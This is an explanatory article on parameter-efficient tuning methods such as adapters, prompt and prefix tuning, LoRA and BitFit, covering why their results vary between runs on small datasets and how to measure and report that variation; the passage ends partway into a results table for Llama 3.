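# Parameter-efficient tuning on few labelled examples: why results vary between runs and what to do about it

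## Tuning a small part of a pretrained model on few examples

Parameter-efficient tuning is a family of methods for adapting a large pretrained model to a particular task. A model's parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and a language model has from about a hundred million to hundreds of billions of them or more. Parameter-efficient tuning trains a small share of these numbers, or a small set of newly added ones, and freezes the rest at their existing values. Engineers use it to save memory and storage, and also when they have very few labelled examples (texts paired with the right answer). With so few examples, repeating the same training on the same data with different random choices can produce a good model in one run and a useless one in another.

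### Pretraining, full fine-tuning and freezing

A language model acquires most of its ability in pretraining, when it learns to predict hidden or following words in a very large body of unlabelled text. Almost all the models relevant here are Transformers. A Transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), maps each token to a vector of d numbers called its embedding, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. The attention part computes a query, a key and a value for each position, and the match between queries and keys determines how much of each value goes to each position. A feed-forward network then transforms the vector at each position separately. Most of this arithmetic has the form Wx + b, where a weight matrix W multiplies the input x and a bias vector b shifts the result. The weight matrices hold nearly all the parameters.

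Full fine-tuning continues training on the labelled examples of one task and updates every parameter. It works well, but each task needs its own copy of the whole model. For GPT-3, OpenAI's model with 175 billion parameters, a copy takes 350 gigabytes. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) calculated that storing a hundred fully fine-tuned copies would take about 35 terabytes, against 354 gigabytes for one shared model plus a hundred of their small add-ons. Freezing the shared model also saves memory during training, because Adam, the usual optimiser, keeps two running averages for every parameter it trains. For GPT-3, this reduced the memory needed from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes.

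*Adapters* (2023), which describes a software library for these methods, puts them all into one formula. Let Θ be the frozen pretrained parameters and Φ the trainable ones, which may be new or may be a subset of Θ. Training on a dataset D then looks for

Φ* = arg min L(D; {Θ, Φ}),

the values of Φ that make the loss L, a measure of the model's errors, as small as possible. The methods differ in what Φ is, where it sits and what values it has before the first training step.

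### Adapters and soft prompts

An adapter is a small two-layer network that sits inside each layer of the frozen model. It squeezes a vector h of d numbers down to r numbers, applies a simple nonlinear function f, expands the result back to d numbers and adds it to the original. In the notation of *Improving Data and Parameter Efficiency of Neural Language Models Using Representation Analysis* (2025), with f for the nonlinearity:

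z = W_up f(W_down h) + h.

An adapter with bottleneck width r has 2rd + r + d parameters, counting biases, so with d = 768 and r = 64 it has 99,136. *Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning for NLP* (Houlsby, Giurgiu and colleagues, 2019) introduced the original design, which places two adapters in each layer, one after attention and one after the feed-forward network. It also trains the layer-normalisation parameters, which rescale and shift the vectors between the parts. A common later variant keeps only the second adapter. The adapter weights start as random draws from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.01. These small values make the first term of the formula nearly zero, so z starts very close to h.

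Prompt tuning trains vectors that are added to the model's input and leaves the model itself unchanged. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, put a matrix P of p trainable vectors in front of the embedded text X, so that the model receives [P; X]. These vectors are called a soft prompt because they need not correspond to any word. Each has the same length d as a word embedding, so the method trains p × d numbers. For the largest version of T5, a Google model with 11 billion parameters, a prompt of five vectors has 20,480. The vectors can start as uniform random numbers between −0.5 and 0.5, as embeddings of words drawn at random from the 5,000 most common tokens, or as embeddings of the class names. Training so few numbers works less well in smaller models. According to *Scaling Down to Scale Up* (2023), a guide to parameter-efficient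 methods, prompt tuning becomes comparable with full fine-tuning only in models of around 10 billion parameters.

Prefix tuning acts on every layer directly, whereas a soft prompt at the input affects later layers only through earlier ones. Li and Liang (2021), in *Prefix-Tuning*, add p trainable keys and values at every layer, so attention uses [P_k; K] and [P_v; V] instead of the ordinary keys K and values V. In a model with L layers of width d, this adds 2Lpd trainable numbers, or 491,520 for ten positions in the medium-sized GPT-2. Li and Liang found that training these numbers directly was unstable and very sensitive to the learning rate (the size of each training step) and to the starting values. They therefore train a smaller matrix with random starting values, along with a feed-forward network that turns it into the prefix. After training, they keep the prefix and discard the network.

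P-tuning, from Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *GPT Understands, Too*, also trains input vectors, but spreads them through a template, before and after the text and around the blank that the model has to fill:

{h_0, …, h_i, e(x), h_(i+1), …, h_m, e(y)}.

Here e(x) is the embedded text, e(y) is the embedded target and each h is a trainable vector. A small recurrent network (an LSTM) followed by a feed-forward network produces the h vectors from random starting values. Liu and colleagues used these networks instead of training the vectors directly because, they argued, gradient descent from a random start changes the vectors only within a small neighbourhood and easily gets stuck there. They also thought that adjacent prompt vectors should depend on one another.

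The name "P-tuning" can mislead in two ways. In their few-shot experiments on language-understanding tasks, Liu and colleagues trained the prompt vectors together with the whole pretrained model, so those scores are not results of parameter-efficient tuning. The later method P-tuning v2 puts trainable vectors at every layer, which makes it a form of prefix tuning.

### LoRA, BitFit and IA3

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, changes what a weight matrix does without touching the matrix. Hu and colleagues keep the pretrained W frozen and add the product of two thin matrices:

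W + (α/r)BA.

If W has n_out rows and n_in columns, then B is n_out by r and A is r by n_in. The rank r is a small number such as 8, and α is a constant fixed before training. Dividing by r reduces the need to retune other settings when the rank changes. A starts with random normal values and B with zeros, so BA is initially zero and the model starts out identical to the pretrained one. The random values in A still determine the directions in which B can first move. After training, one can add the product into W, so the tuned model runs as fast as the original. Adapters cannot be merged in this way, and in one measurement on the medium-sized GPT-2, with short inputs processed one at a time, they made the model 20 to 30 per cent slower.

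A 4096 by 4096 matrix has 16,777,216 weights. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the number of LoRA parameters for one matrix as r(n_in + n_out), where r is the rank. At rank 8, that is 8 × (4096 + 4096) = 65,536, or 1/256 of the full matrix. Doubling the rank doubles the count. LoRA parameters are an even smaller share of the whole model, since people usually attach LoRA to only some of the matrices; Hu and colleagues mostly chose the query and value matrices.

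*BitFit* (Ben-Zaken, Ravfogel and Goldberg, 2021) trains only the bias vectors that the model already has, such as b_q in the query computation W_q x + b_q, and the task's output layer. In BERT, the Google model used most in the paper, the biases make up less than 0.1 per cent of all parameters. The biases start at their pretrained values, so nothing in the body of the model is random at the start. The choice of parameters matters as well as their number. When Ben-Zaken and colleagues trained an equally large random selection instead, the average score on GLUE, a standard collection of language tasks, fell from 82.4 to 78.5.

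IA3 multiplies where BitFit adds. It inserts three trainable vectors per layer, l_k, l_v and l_f, which rescale the keys, the values and the activations in the feed-forward network, element by element:

l_k ⊙ K,  l_v ⊙ V,  l_f ⊙ f(W_1 x).

IA3's vectors are multipliers that start at one, so this method too begins with the pretrained model unchanged and adds no random initial values.

How much of the model these methods tune depends on their settings and on what one counts. *PEFT-Bench* (Belanec, Pecher and colleagues, 2025) ran five of the methods on the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.

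| Method | Setting | Parameters in training |
|---|---|---|
| IA3 | keys, values and one feed-forward module | 196,608 |
| Prompt tuning | 100 vectors | 409,600 |
| LoRA | rank 16, on key, value and one feed-forward matrix | 14,680,064 |
| Prefix tuning | 32 positions per layer | 34,177,536 |
| P-tuning | 100 vectors | 53,130,752 |

P-tuning and prompt tuning both give the model 100 vectors, but P-tuning trains about 130 times as many parameters. Nearly all of the extra parameters belong to a network that generates the vectors and that the user discards after training. These parameters affect the course of training, so they count when one compares a method's size with how much its results vary between runs.

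### Two ways of producing a label

An encoder model such as BERT or RoBERTa turns a text into vectors rather than generating text. To classify with it, one adds a classification head, a new layer that takes the vector h of a special first token and computes one score per class, W_c h + b_c. The predicted class is the one with the highest score. For three classes and a width of 1,024, the head has only 3,075 parameters. Pretraining supplies no values for them, so the head's weights start at random and are trained along with whatever else the method trains. Even a BitFit run on an encoder therefore has a random component. A later section covers the effects of the head's starting values.

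Generative models such as GPT, T5 and Llama write the label as text. The user writes each example as text, and the model learns to continue it with the right word. For an inference task, Belanec and colleagues instruct the model to classify a premise and a hypothesis as "entailment", "contradiction" or "neutral" and to answer with the class only. This format needs no new layer, and the model can use what it learned about the label words in pretraining. It also allows a new kind of failure, because the model chooses from its entire vocabulary and may produce something that isn't a label. Encoders can use a related format, in which the label is a word that fills a blank in a sentence, as in the few-shot experiments of Liu and colleagues.

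### The small benchmarks

Four datasets appear often in research on this subject. RTE belongs to GLUE, and the other three to its harder successor, SuperGLUE. The sizes below come from Belanec and colleagues.

| Dataset | Task | Classes | Training examples | Test examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CB | Does the premise entail the hypothesis, contradict it or neither? | 3 | 250 | 56 |
| COPA | Which of two sentences is the more plausible cause or effect? | 2 | 400 | 100 |
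| WSC | Does the marked pronoun refer to the marked noun? | 2 | 554 | 104 |
| RTE | Does one sentence entail the other? | 2 | 2,490 | 277 |

The organisers of both benchmarks keep the official test labels private, so researchers often use the official validation set as the test set, as in these sizes, and hold back a tenth of the training examples for validation. For CB, this leaves 225 examples for training and 25 for choosing between models. One more correct answer on CB's test set raises accuracy by 1.8 percentage points, compared with 0.4 on RTE.

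*Revisiting Parameter-Efficient Tuning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2022) defines a low-resource task as one with fewer than 1,000 training examples. By that measure CB, COPA and WSC are low-resource and RTE is not, although RTE results also vary widely. Few-shot tuning uses even fewer examples, from a handful to a few dozen per class. The few-shot version of SuperGLUE that Liu and colleagues used has 32 training examples for each task, and they added at most 32 for validation.

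A run is one complete training of one configuration with one seed. The seed is the number that determines every random choice in the run: the starting values of the new parameters, the order of the examples, and which units of the network dropout disables at each step to discourage memorising. Run-to-run spread is how much scores differ between runs that share everything except the seed. Researchers usually report it as a standard deviation.

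### Why the spread is a puzzle

There is good reason to expect steady results from tuning few parameters. A model with 125 million adjustable parameters can fit 225 examples in countless ways, most of which will not carry over to new text, a problem called overfitting. A method that can adjust only a few hundred thousand parameters has fewer ways to overfit, so different seeds should give similar results.

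The evidence supports part of the argument. Ben-Zaken and colleagues report that full fine-tuning usually reached nearly 100 per cent accuracy on its training data, and that the gap between training and test error was substantially smaller with BitFit. When they trained on subsets of SQuAD, a question-answering dataset, BitFit did better on the small subsets and full fine-tuning did better on the large ones. Chen and colleagues found that full fine-tuning converged faster than the parameter-efficient methods, in under 100 steps on COPA, and suspect that this speed leads to overfitting when data is scarce.

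Tuning fewer parameters did not make results steady. When Chen and colleagues ran identical set-ups with 20 different seeds on the four datasets above, the best and worst runs could differ by more than 30 points, with parameter-efficient methods as well as with full fine-tuning. Early papers on these methods had already reported unstable training. Houlsby and colleagues trained their adapters on GLUE five times with different seeds, "due to training instability", and kept the run with the best validation score. Li and Liang built their generating network because the plain prefix did not train reliably.

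One weakness in the argument is that training a small number of parameters can still change a model a great deal. Ben-Zaken and colleagues froze BERT's body and measured an average GLUE score of 62.1 when they trained only the classifier. When they also trained the biases, which make up 0.09 per cent of the parameters, the average was 82.4, level with full fine-tuning. Houlsby and colleagues removed adapters from a trained model. Removing them from any single layer lowered performance by at most 2 per cent, but removing all of them reduced the model to the majority-class score, the accuracy of always predicting the most common label. The few parameters that a run trains can therefore determine whether the model works at all, and their final values depend on the path that training takes as well as on how many there are.

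## Measuring how much results vary between runs

A gap of 30 points between the best and worst of 20 runs is clearly a problem, but estimating the true spread, finding its sources and telling whether another method varies less are harder. Pecher, Srba and Bielikova (2024), in *A Survey on Stability of Learning with Limited Labelled Data*, collected 415 papers that deal with the effects of randomness, and in 254 of them the researchers only noted the problem. Changing only the seed can change how models rank, so a method may rank first because its runs were lucky.

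Measuring the spread properly means listing the random choices, varying one while controlling the others, and then reporting the whole distribution of scores.

### The sources of randomness

| Source | What it decides | How to control it |
|---|---|---|
| Starting values | Where the new parameters begin | A seed of its own |
| Data order | Which examples share a batch, and when the model sees them | A seed of its own |
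| Dropout | Which units are switched off at each step | A seed of its own, or no dropout |
| Labelled examples | Which texts from a larger pool get a label | One fixed list, or several drawn at random |
| Data split | Which examples serve for training, validation and testing | One fixed split, or several drawn at random |
| Hardware | The order in which a GPU adds numbers in parallel | Deterministic mode, same machine and software |

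Researchers normally fix the labelled examples and the split before the runs begin, so a published run-to-run spread doesn't include the variation that comes from choosing them. Someone about to label 200 texts of their own still faces that variation.

People often forget that hardware can make results vary even when the seed is fixed. Computers round the result of every addition, so a sum depends slightly on the order of its terms, and a GPU working in parallel does not always add them in the same order. The differences are tiny at first but can grow over thousands of updates.

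### Varying one source at a time

The obvious experiment holds everything fixed except, say, the starting values, and looks at how much the scores move. The trouble is that the answer may depend on the data order one happened to fix. Write the score of a run with starting values i and data order j as

score = μ + a_i + b_j + c_ij,

where μ is the overall mean, a_i is the average effect of those starting values, b_j is the average effect of that order, and c_ij is the interaction, the part that belongs to this particular pairing. Let A, B and C be the variances of the three terms. (A variance is the square of a standard deviation.) Varying only the starting values, and averaging over many data orders, gives a variance of A + C. Varying only the order gives B + C, and varying both gives A + B + C. The interaction therefore counts in both of the single-source experiments, and their variances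 can add up to more than the total.

Pecher, Srba and Bielikova (2024), in *On Sensitivity of Learning with Limited Labelled Data*, built a procedure around this problem. To study one factor, they fix all the others at a random setting, train N models that differ only in the factor of interest, and record the mean and standard deviation of the N scores. They repeat this for M different settings of the other factors. The average of the M standard deviations is what the factor contributes. The standard deviation of the M means is what all the other factors contribute. A separate set of N × M runs, with everything varying, gives the overall spread. The importance score is then

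importance = (factor's contribution − contribution of the others) / overall spread.

A score above zero means that the factor and its interactions affect results more than everything else combined. More than one factor can score above zero at once, because a shared interaction counts toward the score of each factor involved.

For fine-tuning, Pecher and colleagues used N = 10 and M = 100 on the base versions of BERT and RoBERTa, with 1,000 labelled examples from each of seven classification datasets. The data split had the highest average importance, 0.52, followed by the choice of labelled examples at 0.34. Data order and starting values mattered on the three two-class datasets, with average importance of 0.25 and 0.19. On the datasets with more classes, data order fell to −0.14, and starting values fell to −0.30 for BERT and 0.04 for RoBERTa.

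The results for BERT on SST-2, a two-class sentiment task, show how strongly the sources of variation interact. The overall standard deviation was 0.97 points. The choice of examples contributed 0.93, the split 0.94, the starting values 0.83 and the data order 0.85. Changing any one of these varies the results nearly as much as changing all four, and the squares of the four contributions add up to more than three times the total variance.

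Measuring the effect of one factor while holding the others at a single setting can give a badly misleading estimate, even with many runs. Pecher and colleagues trained BERT 1,000 times on CoLA, where the model judges whether a sentence is grammatical, changing only the starting values, and got a standard deviation of 2.48. The standard deviation averaged 1.06 across 100 settings of the other factors.

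These experiments used full fine-tuning, so they don't show that the same ranking of factors holds for adapters or LoRA. A new split also changes the test set, so some of the split's apparent importance must come from sampling error in the test score. Still, the spread measured on one fixed set of examples probably understates the variation another person will see with a different set of the same size.

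The full procedure takes 1,000 runs per factor. In a check on in-context learning, where the examples go into the prompt and nothing is trained, 20 settings with 10 runs each gave stable results. The test set was harder to reduce. With 10 settings and 500 test examples, the measured importance of the choice of labelled examples dropped from 0.56 to zero, and CB has only 56 test examples, far fewer than 500.

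### Starting values and data order on COPA

Chen and colleagues separated only two sources of randomness in parameter-efficient methods, the starting values and the data order. They tuned RoBERTa-base on COPA's few hundred examples with a different seed for each source, and compared this with using a single seed for both. Each figure below is the standard deviation of accuracy over 20 runs, in percentage points.

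| Method | Starting values only | Data order only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 4.55 | 3.32 | 3.36 |
| Adapter | 5.40 | 7.36 | 5.42 |
| Prefix tuning | 5.13 | 4.97 | 5.07 |
| LoRA | 7.93 | 8.56 | 9.05 |
| BitFit | 2.29 | 4.00 | 3.72 |

If the two sources acted independently on LoRA, varying both would have given √(7.93² + 8.56²) = 11.7. The observed 9.05 is only slightly above the figure for either source alone, which is consistent with a strong interaction between them. Fixing the starting values of a LoRA run would therefore leave most of the spread.

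With adapters, varying data order alone produced more spread than varying data order and starting values together. This can happen because the formula describes an average over many starting values, and one particular set of them may be unusually sensitive to data order. The difference could also be due to chance. If the scores follow a normal distribution, two sets of 20 runs with the same true spread would differ by this much about one time in five.

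BitFit is the only row where the first two columns differ by more than chance would easily produce, and one such difference among five rows is weak evidence. The difference is consistent with what BitFit trains, since only the classification head starts from random values.

Much of the spread in the prefix-tuning row may come from models that are close to guessing. Prefix tuning averaged 55.35 per cent on COPA, with a standard deviation of 5.07 points. A model that guessed at random on each of COPA's 100 test questions would average 50 per cent, with a standard deviation of 5 points.

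### How far to trust a standard deviation

A standard deviation from a few runs is itself a rough estimate. If scores follow a normal distribution and n runs give a standard deviation s, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true value σ is

s √((n − 1)/χ²_high) ≤ σ ≤ s √((n − 1)/χ²_low),

where χ²_low and χ²_high are the 2.5 and 97.5 per cent points of the chi-squared distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. In practice one multiplies s by two numbers that depend only on n.

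| Runs | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.52 s | 6.28 s |
| 5 | 0.60 s | 2.87 s |
| 10 | 0.69 s | 1.83 s |
| 20 | 0.76 s | 1.46 s |
| 100 | 0.88 s | 1.16 s |

LoRA's standard deviation of 9.05 on COPA, estimated from 20 runs, has a 95% confidence interval of about 6.9 to 13.2. If another method had a standard deviation of 13.0 from five runs, its interval would be about 7.8 to 37. These estimates are too imprecise to show that the second method is less stable.

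*AQLoRA* (Islam, 2026) reports a difference in variance between two methods that nearly disappeared with more runs. AQLoRA is a variant of QLoRA, which trains LoRA matrices on top of a frozen model stored in 4-bit numbers. With three seeds for each method on phi-1.5, a model with 1.4 billion parameters, the variance of AQLoRA's scores was 71 times that of QLoRA's, with a p-value of 0.03. The ratio fell to 1.9 with four runs of each method and to 1.2 with six. It was so high at first because QLoRA's first three scores happened to be close together, at 74.74, 74.71 and 74.80. Its fourth was 74.30.

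Large ratios between the variances of two methods can easily arise by chance when each method has only three runs. If both methods have normally distributed scores with the same true variance, the probability that the larger sample variance is at least k times the smaller is 2/(1 + k). The probability of at least a tenfold difference is therefore 18 per cent.

Underestimating the spread between runs also makes differences between averages look more certain than they are. Islam compared two methods that both used a modified LoRA scaling and found a gap of 0.29 points with three seeds (p = 0.005). With six seeds the gap was similar, at 0.32 points, but p rose to 0.14 because the standard deviations had grown from about 0.06 to about 0.35.

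In the same experiments, Islam trained AQLoRA three times with one seed and got a standard deviation of 0.24, against 0.25 for six different seeds. The training did not use the GPU's deterministic mode, so much of the apparent effect of the seed may have come from the hardware. By the table above, though, the true standard deviation behind the 0.24 could be anywhere from 0.12 to 1.5. The training set also had about 170,000 examples, far more than in few-shot tuning. None of the three COPA conditions held both seeds fixed, so they cannot show how much the hardware contributed there. People rarely repeat a seed, but a few repeats would show how much the hardware contributes in a particular set-up, and they should come before any claim about what the seed does.

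### Why collapsed runs break the calculation

The intervals above assume that scores cluster around one value. When some runs collapse, the scores often form two groups, one from working models and one from useless ones. Suppose that one run in ten collapses and scores 30 points below the rest, which all score about the same. The true standard deviation is then 30 × √(0.1 × 0.9) = 9 points, close to LoRA's figure on COPA, but the working runs lie about 3 points above the mean and the collapsed runs about 27 points below it.

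If a method collapses in 10 per cent of runs, a set of five independent runs will include no collapse 59 per cent of the time. The experimenter would then report a tiny spread and a confidence interval that is far too narrow. The bootstrap, which resamples the observed scores, avoids assuming that scores are normally distributed, but it can't produce a collapse that none of the runs had.

It is better to count collapsed runs separately and to give an interval for the collapse rate too. If none of n runs collapses, the 95 per cent upper limit on the true collapse rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is 45 per cent for five runs and 14 per cent for twenty.

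### When a small spread means that nothing was learned

On WSC, Chen and colleagues obtained an accuracy of 63.46 with a standard deviation of 0.0 over 20 runs for each of full fine-tuning, adapters, LoRA and BitFit. This is 66 correct answers out of 104, the score a model gets by always answering that the pronoun does not refer to the noun. Judged by standard deviation alone, these results would be the most reliable in the study, even though the models are almost certainly useless.

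BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, showed the same pattern with only 500 training examples. Full fine-tuning scored 62.17 ± 0.0 and BitFit 62.16 ± 0.04, while a model that always answered yes would score 62.17 per cent on the validation set. LoRA's 60.48 ± 4.74 looks worse in both mean and spread, but at least some of its runs were not just repeating one label.

Averaging scores over tasks can hide how much results vary between runs. LoRA's standard deviations on the three low-resource tasks were 9.62 for CB, 9.05 for COPA and zero for WSC. The standard deviation of the average of the three scores was 4.32, partly because independent variations cancel out and partly because the WSC score was the same in every run.

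### Measures beyond the standard deviation

Two models can reach the same accuracy by getting different examples right. Du and Nguyen (2023), in *Measuring the Instability of Fine-Tuning*, give an extreme case in which one model is correct only on the first half of the test set and the other only on the second half. Both score 50 per cent, so the standard deviation of their accuracy is zero even though their predictions differ on every example.

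Pairwise disagreement catches this. It is the share of test examples on which two runs predict different labels, averaged over all pairs of runs. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) uses the reverse measure, consistency, and adds correct-consistency, which counts only the examples that both runs get right. Fleiss' kappa corrects agreement for chance:

κ = (p_a − p_e)/(1 − p_e),

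where p_a is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement one would expect from how often the runs use each label. The measures behave quite differently in the two awkward cases.

| Measure | Two runs correct on opposite halves | Two runs that always give WSC's common label |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 0 | 0 |
| Pairwise disagreement | 100% | 0% |
| Consistency | 0% | 100% |
| Correct-consistency | 0% | 63.46% |
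| Fleiss' kappa | −1 | undefined (0/0) |

One cannot identify a collapse from any measure of agreement without also checking the accuracy or the predicted labels, although an undefined kappa is a clear warning.

Finer measures use more than the predicted labels. Jensen-Shannon divergence compares the probabilities that two runs assign to each class, so it detects a change in confidence even when the label stays the same. Representation measures compare the vectors inside the models. For example, linear centred kernel alignment measures whether the same pairs of examples have similar vectors in both models. However, high similarity between runs doesn't necessarily mean that they succeeded. When Du and Nguyen raised the learning rate until 9 to 13 of every 20 runs failed, the failed runs had more similar internal vectors than the successful ones, probably because training had barely moved the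 vectors from their pretrained values.

Ordinary runs can have similar accuracy but make different predictions, so it is worth measuring more than the standard deviation of accuracy. When Du and Nguyen fully fine-tuned BERT-large on RTE ten times, accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.8 points, but an average pair of runs disagreed on 13.8 per cent of the test examples. On MRPC, where the model decides whether two sentences mean the same, a stabilising method called Mixout had the smallest standard deviation of the five training schemes but was the second least stable by pairwise disagreement. The measures agreed best when the spread was large, so a second measure is most useful when the standard deviation is small. Where computing time is short, Du and Nguyen suggest using one measure of predictions and one of representations. Disagreement is more useful to someone who will only use the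 model's labels, and calculating it from saved predictions takes almost no extra computation.

### What to report

Researchers should report every run's score first, in a table or as dots on a plot. Twenty numbers take up one line, and readers can compute any other statistic from them. Alongside the scores, researchers should give the median, the worst score, and the share of failed runs, which Du and Nguyen define as runs that score at or below the majority-class score. The majority-class score has to use the same metric as the results, because always predicting the most common label gives a much lower F1 score than accuracy when F1 is averaged over the classes.

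If 18 of 20 runs score 70 and the other two score 40, the mean is 67 and the standard deviation is 9.2. A reader who saw only those two figures would picture scores scattered between about 50 and 85. The median of 70, the worst score of 40 and the failure rate of 10 per cent together show that most runs succeeded and a few collapsed. Retraining may therefore help, because a user who can detect a collapse on validation data can discard that run and train again.

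The report should also say how many runs there were, which random choices varied between them, whether the labelled examples stayed the same, and whether the GPU ran in deterministic mode. To compare two methods, one can run both with the same seeds and data splits and look at the difference within each pair. Pairing removes the variation that comes from an easy or hard split. It is less effective at removing variation from the seed, because the same seed produces unrelated starting values in an adapter and in a LoRA matrix.

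## What repeated runs show across methods and tasks

Three studies include enough repeated runs on small datasets to compare how much each method's results vary between runs. Two used encoders with a classification head, and the third used a generative model. They disagree about which method is steadiest, partly because one or two collapsed runs can determine which method looks unsteady.

### RoBERTa on twelve tasks

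In 2022 Chen and colleagues tuned RoBERTa-base, which has 125 million parameters, on twelve tasks from GLUE and SuperGLUE. They ran 20 seeds on the eight tasks with fewer than 10,000 training examples and ten seeds on the other four. Each run lasted up to 50 epochs (passes through the training data) but stopped early if the validation loss went ten epochs without improving. In a second experiment they cut seven of the larger tasks to 500 training examples, used another 1,000 for validation, and again ran 20 seeds.

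The table gives the mean and standard deviation over 20 runs. Scores are F1 for CB and accuracy for the other tasks. In WiC, the model decides whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and in QNLI, whether a sentence answers a question. MNLI is a three-way inference task, like CB.

| Task and training examples | Full fine-tuning | Adapter | Prefix tuning | LoRA | BitFit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
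| CB, 225 | 70.0 ± 13.3 | 77.5 ± 13.2 | 46.6 ± 5.7 | 82.1 ± 9.6 | 81.1 ± 8.9 |
| COPA, 360 | 54.7 ± 3.4 | 65.9 ± 5.4 | 55.4 ± 5.1 | 66.4 ± 9.1 | 56.7 ± 3.7 |
| RTE, 2,241 | 73.8 ± 3.2 | 73.9 ± 1.9 | 57.4 ± 8.0 | 69.7 ± 7.9 | 70.7 ± 10.8 |
| WiC, 4,885 | 65.5 ± 2.0 | 65.1 ± 1.9 | 62.1 ± 1.3 | 61.3 ± 6.7 | 66.0 ± 1.4 |
| QNLI, 500 | 77.5 ± 6.5 | 79.9 ± 1.6 | 70.8 ± 5.2 | 80.9 ± 0.7 | 78.4 ± 2.7 |
| MNLI, 500 | 58.6 ± 6.2 | 60.9 ± 2.9 | 36.4 ± 1.5 | 63.1 ± 2.6 | 61.5 ± 2.1 |
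| SST-2, 500 | 87.9 ± 1.4 | 89.1 ± 0.8 | 82.0 ± 2.8 | 89.1 ± 0.8 | 88.4 ± 8.2 |

On CB and COPA, LoRA averages about 12 points more than full fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues note that He and colleagues found in 2021 that adapters do better than full fine-tuning when data is scarce. The advantage disappears on the four tasks with more than 10,000 examples, where full fine-tuning averages 91.3 and the other methods average between 90.1 and 90.7. So parameter-efficient methods gain the most accuracy on the small tasks, where a single run is also least reliable.

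Even when one method has a much higher average score than another, a single run of each can rank them in the wrong order. If scores on CB were normally distributed with the means and standard deviations above, one run of full fine-tuning would beat one run of LoRA about 23 per cent of the time. On COPA, LoRA and adapters have nearly the same mean, but under the same assumption about one LoRA run in ten would score below 55, compared with one adapter run in fifty.

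Some of the differences between standard deviations are small enough that they could be due to chance. With 20 runs of each method and normally distributed scores, one standard deviation has to be about 1.6 times the other for the difference to be significant at the 5 per cent level in a standard test. On CB, the standard deviations of full fine-tuning, adapters, LoRA and BitFit are all within a factor of 1.5 of each other, so the experiment doesn't show that any of the four varies less between runs than another. On COPA and RTE, LoRA's standard deviation is about two and a half times that of full fine-tuning, well above the threshold.

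Prefix tuning has the lowest or close to the lowest average in every row, and where its deviation is small, this is often because it learned little. On MNLI it scores 36.4, while guessing among three roughly equally common labels would score about 33. On WSC, the other four methods got the majority-class score of 63.46 in every run, but prefix tuning averaged 58.7 ± 4.7. Yet its best run came close to the best run of full fine-tuning on most of the twelve tasks. Earlier papers had reported single runs or best runs of prompt-based methods, and Chen and colleagues think this helps to explain why those papers found the methods competitive.

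### How much one bad run can do

A large standard deviation can come from a single bad run. In the experiments with 500 examples, full fine-tuning often looks like the unstable method, and on QNLI its standard deviation is nine times LoRA's. If one run out of n falls d points below all the others, that run alone produces a standard deviation of about d/√n. With 20 runs, multiplying the standard deviation by 4.5 shows how far a single bad run would have to fall to produce it.

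For full fine-tuning on QNLI, that gives 19 runs at about 79 per cent and one at 50, the score for guessing between two labels. On MNLI, it gives 19 runs at 60 and one at 32, close to the score for guessing among three. For BitFit on SST-2, the sentiment task, it gives 19 runs at 90 and one at 54. Other patterns of scores could produce the same figures, but it would be quite a coincidence if all three calculations gave a score so close to guessing. One collapse in 20 runs of full fine-tuning and none in 20 runs of LoRA is no evidence that full fine-tuning collapses more often.

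A smaller difference remains on three tasks whose figures show no sign of a collapse (SST-2, WiC and STS-B, which measures how similar two sentences are). With 500 examples, full fine-tuning's deviation on these tasks is 1.6 to 1.8 times LoRA's, the reverse of the result on COPA and RTE. One possible reason is that the 500-example experiments had 1,000 validation examples for deciding when to stop, while COPA had 40.

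BitFit scored 70.7 ± 10.8 on RTE over 20 runs, a spread too wide to be explained by a single bad run. If five runs had stuck at the majority-class score of 52.7 and the other 15 had averaged 76.7, the result would be 70.7 ± 10.6. If that is what happened, BitFit's working runs are better on average than those of full fine-tuning, but a quarter of its runs fail. Someone who can recognise a failed run might then reasonably prefer BitFit.

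Chen and colleagues ran a second RTE experiment, again with 20 seeds, which allows a rough check on how repeatable these deviations are. They trained on all 2,490 examples, used half of the official validation set to decide when to stop training, and tested on the other half.

| Method | Deviation in the main experiment | Deviation in the second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 3.2 | 1.4 |
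| Adapter | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| Prefix tuning | 8.0 | 2.7 |
| LoRA | 7.9 | 2.8 |
| BitFit | 10.8 | 10.4 |

Results still varied little between runs for adapters and a lot for BitFit, but LoRA's standard deviation fell by almost two thirds. LoRA's deviation also fell on WiC, from 6.7 in the main experiment to 1.4 with a sample of 5,000 examples, which is almost the same amount of data. Fifteen runs scoring 65 and five scoring 50 would give a deviation of 6.7. Even a deviation calculated from 20 runs therefore describes only one set-up, and a modest change in the data or settings can change it by a factor of three or more.

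In their main results, Chen and colleagues report 94.15 ± 0.0 on SST-2 with its full training set for full fine-tuning, prefix tuning and LoRA alike. This would mean that all three methods got exactly 821 of 872 answers right in every one of ten runs. Giving every example the same label explains the identical scores on WSC, but it can't explain these, because SST-2's two labels are about equally common. An error in the table or in the seeding seems more likely than true stability, so these zeros should not count as evidence that any method is stable.

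### A generative model with eight billion parameters

Most people who use parameter-efficient tuning now apply it to much larger models that generate their answers as text. In their November 2025 benchmark, Belanec and colleagues trained the instruction-tuned Llama 3 on each of seven datasets with five seeds, for 20 epochs. They used the same learning rate for all methods. Their March 2026 version adds BitFit and leaves the other results unchanged.

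The table shows five of the seven datasets. SVAMP has 700 training examples, which are short arithmetic problems. HellaSwag has 39,905, and the task is to choose the most sensible ending to a passage. LNTuning trains only the layer-normalisation parameters. The last row, taken from the benchmark's main results, shows the model before any tuning.

| Method | CB | COPA | SVAMP | HellaSwag | WSC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
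| LoRA | 84.6 ± 13.0 | 97.3 ± 3.4 | 94.8 ± 1.5 | 96.4 ± 1.1 | 24.2 ± 25.8 |
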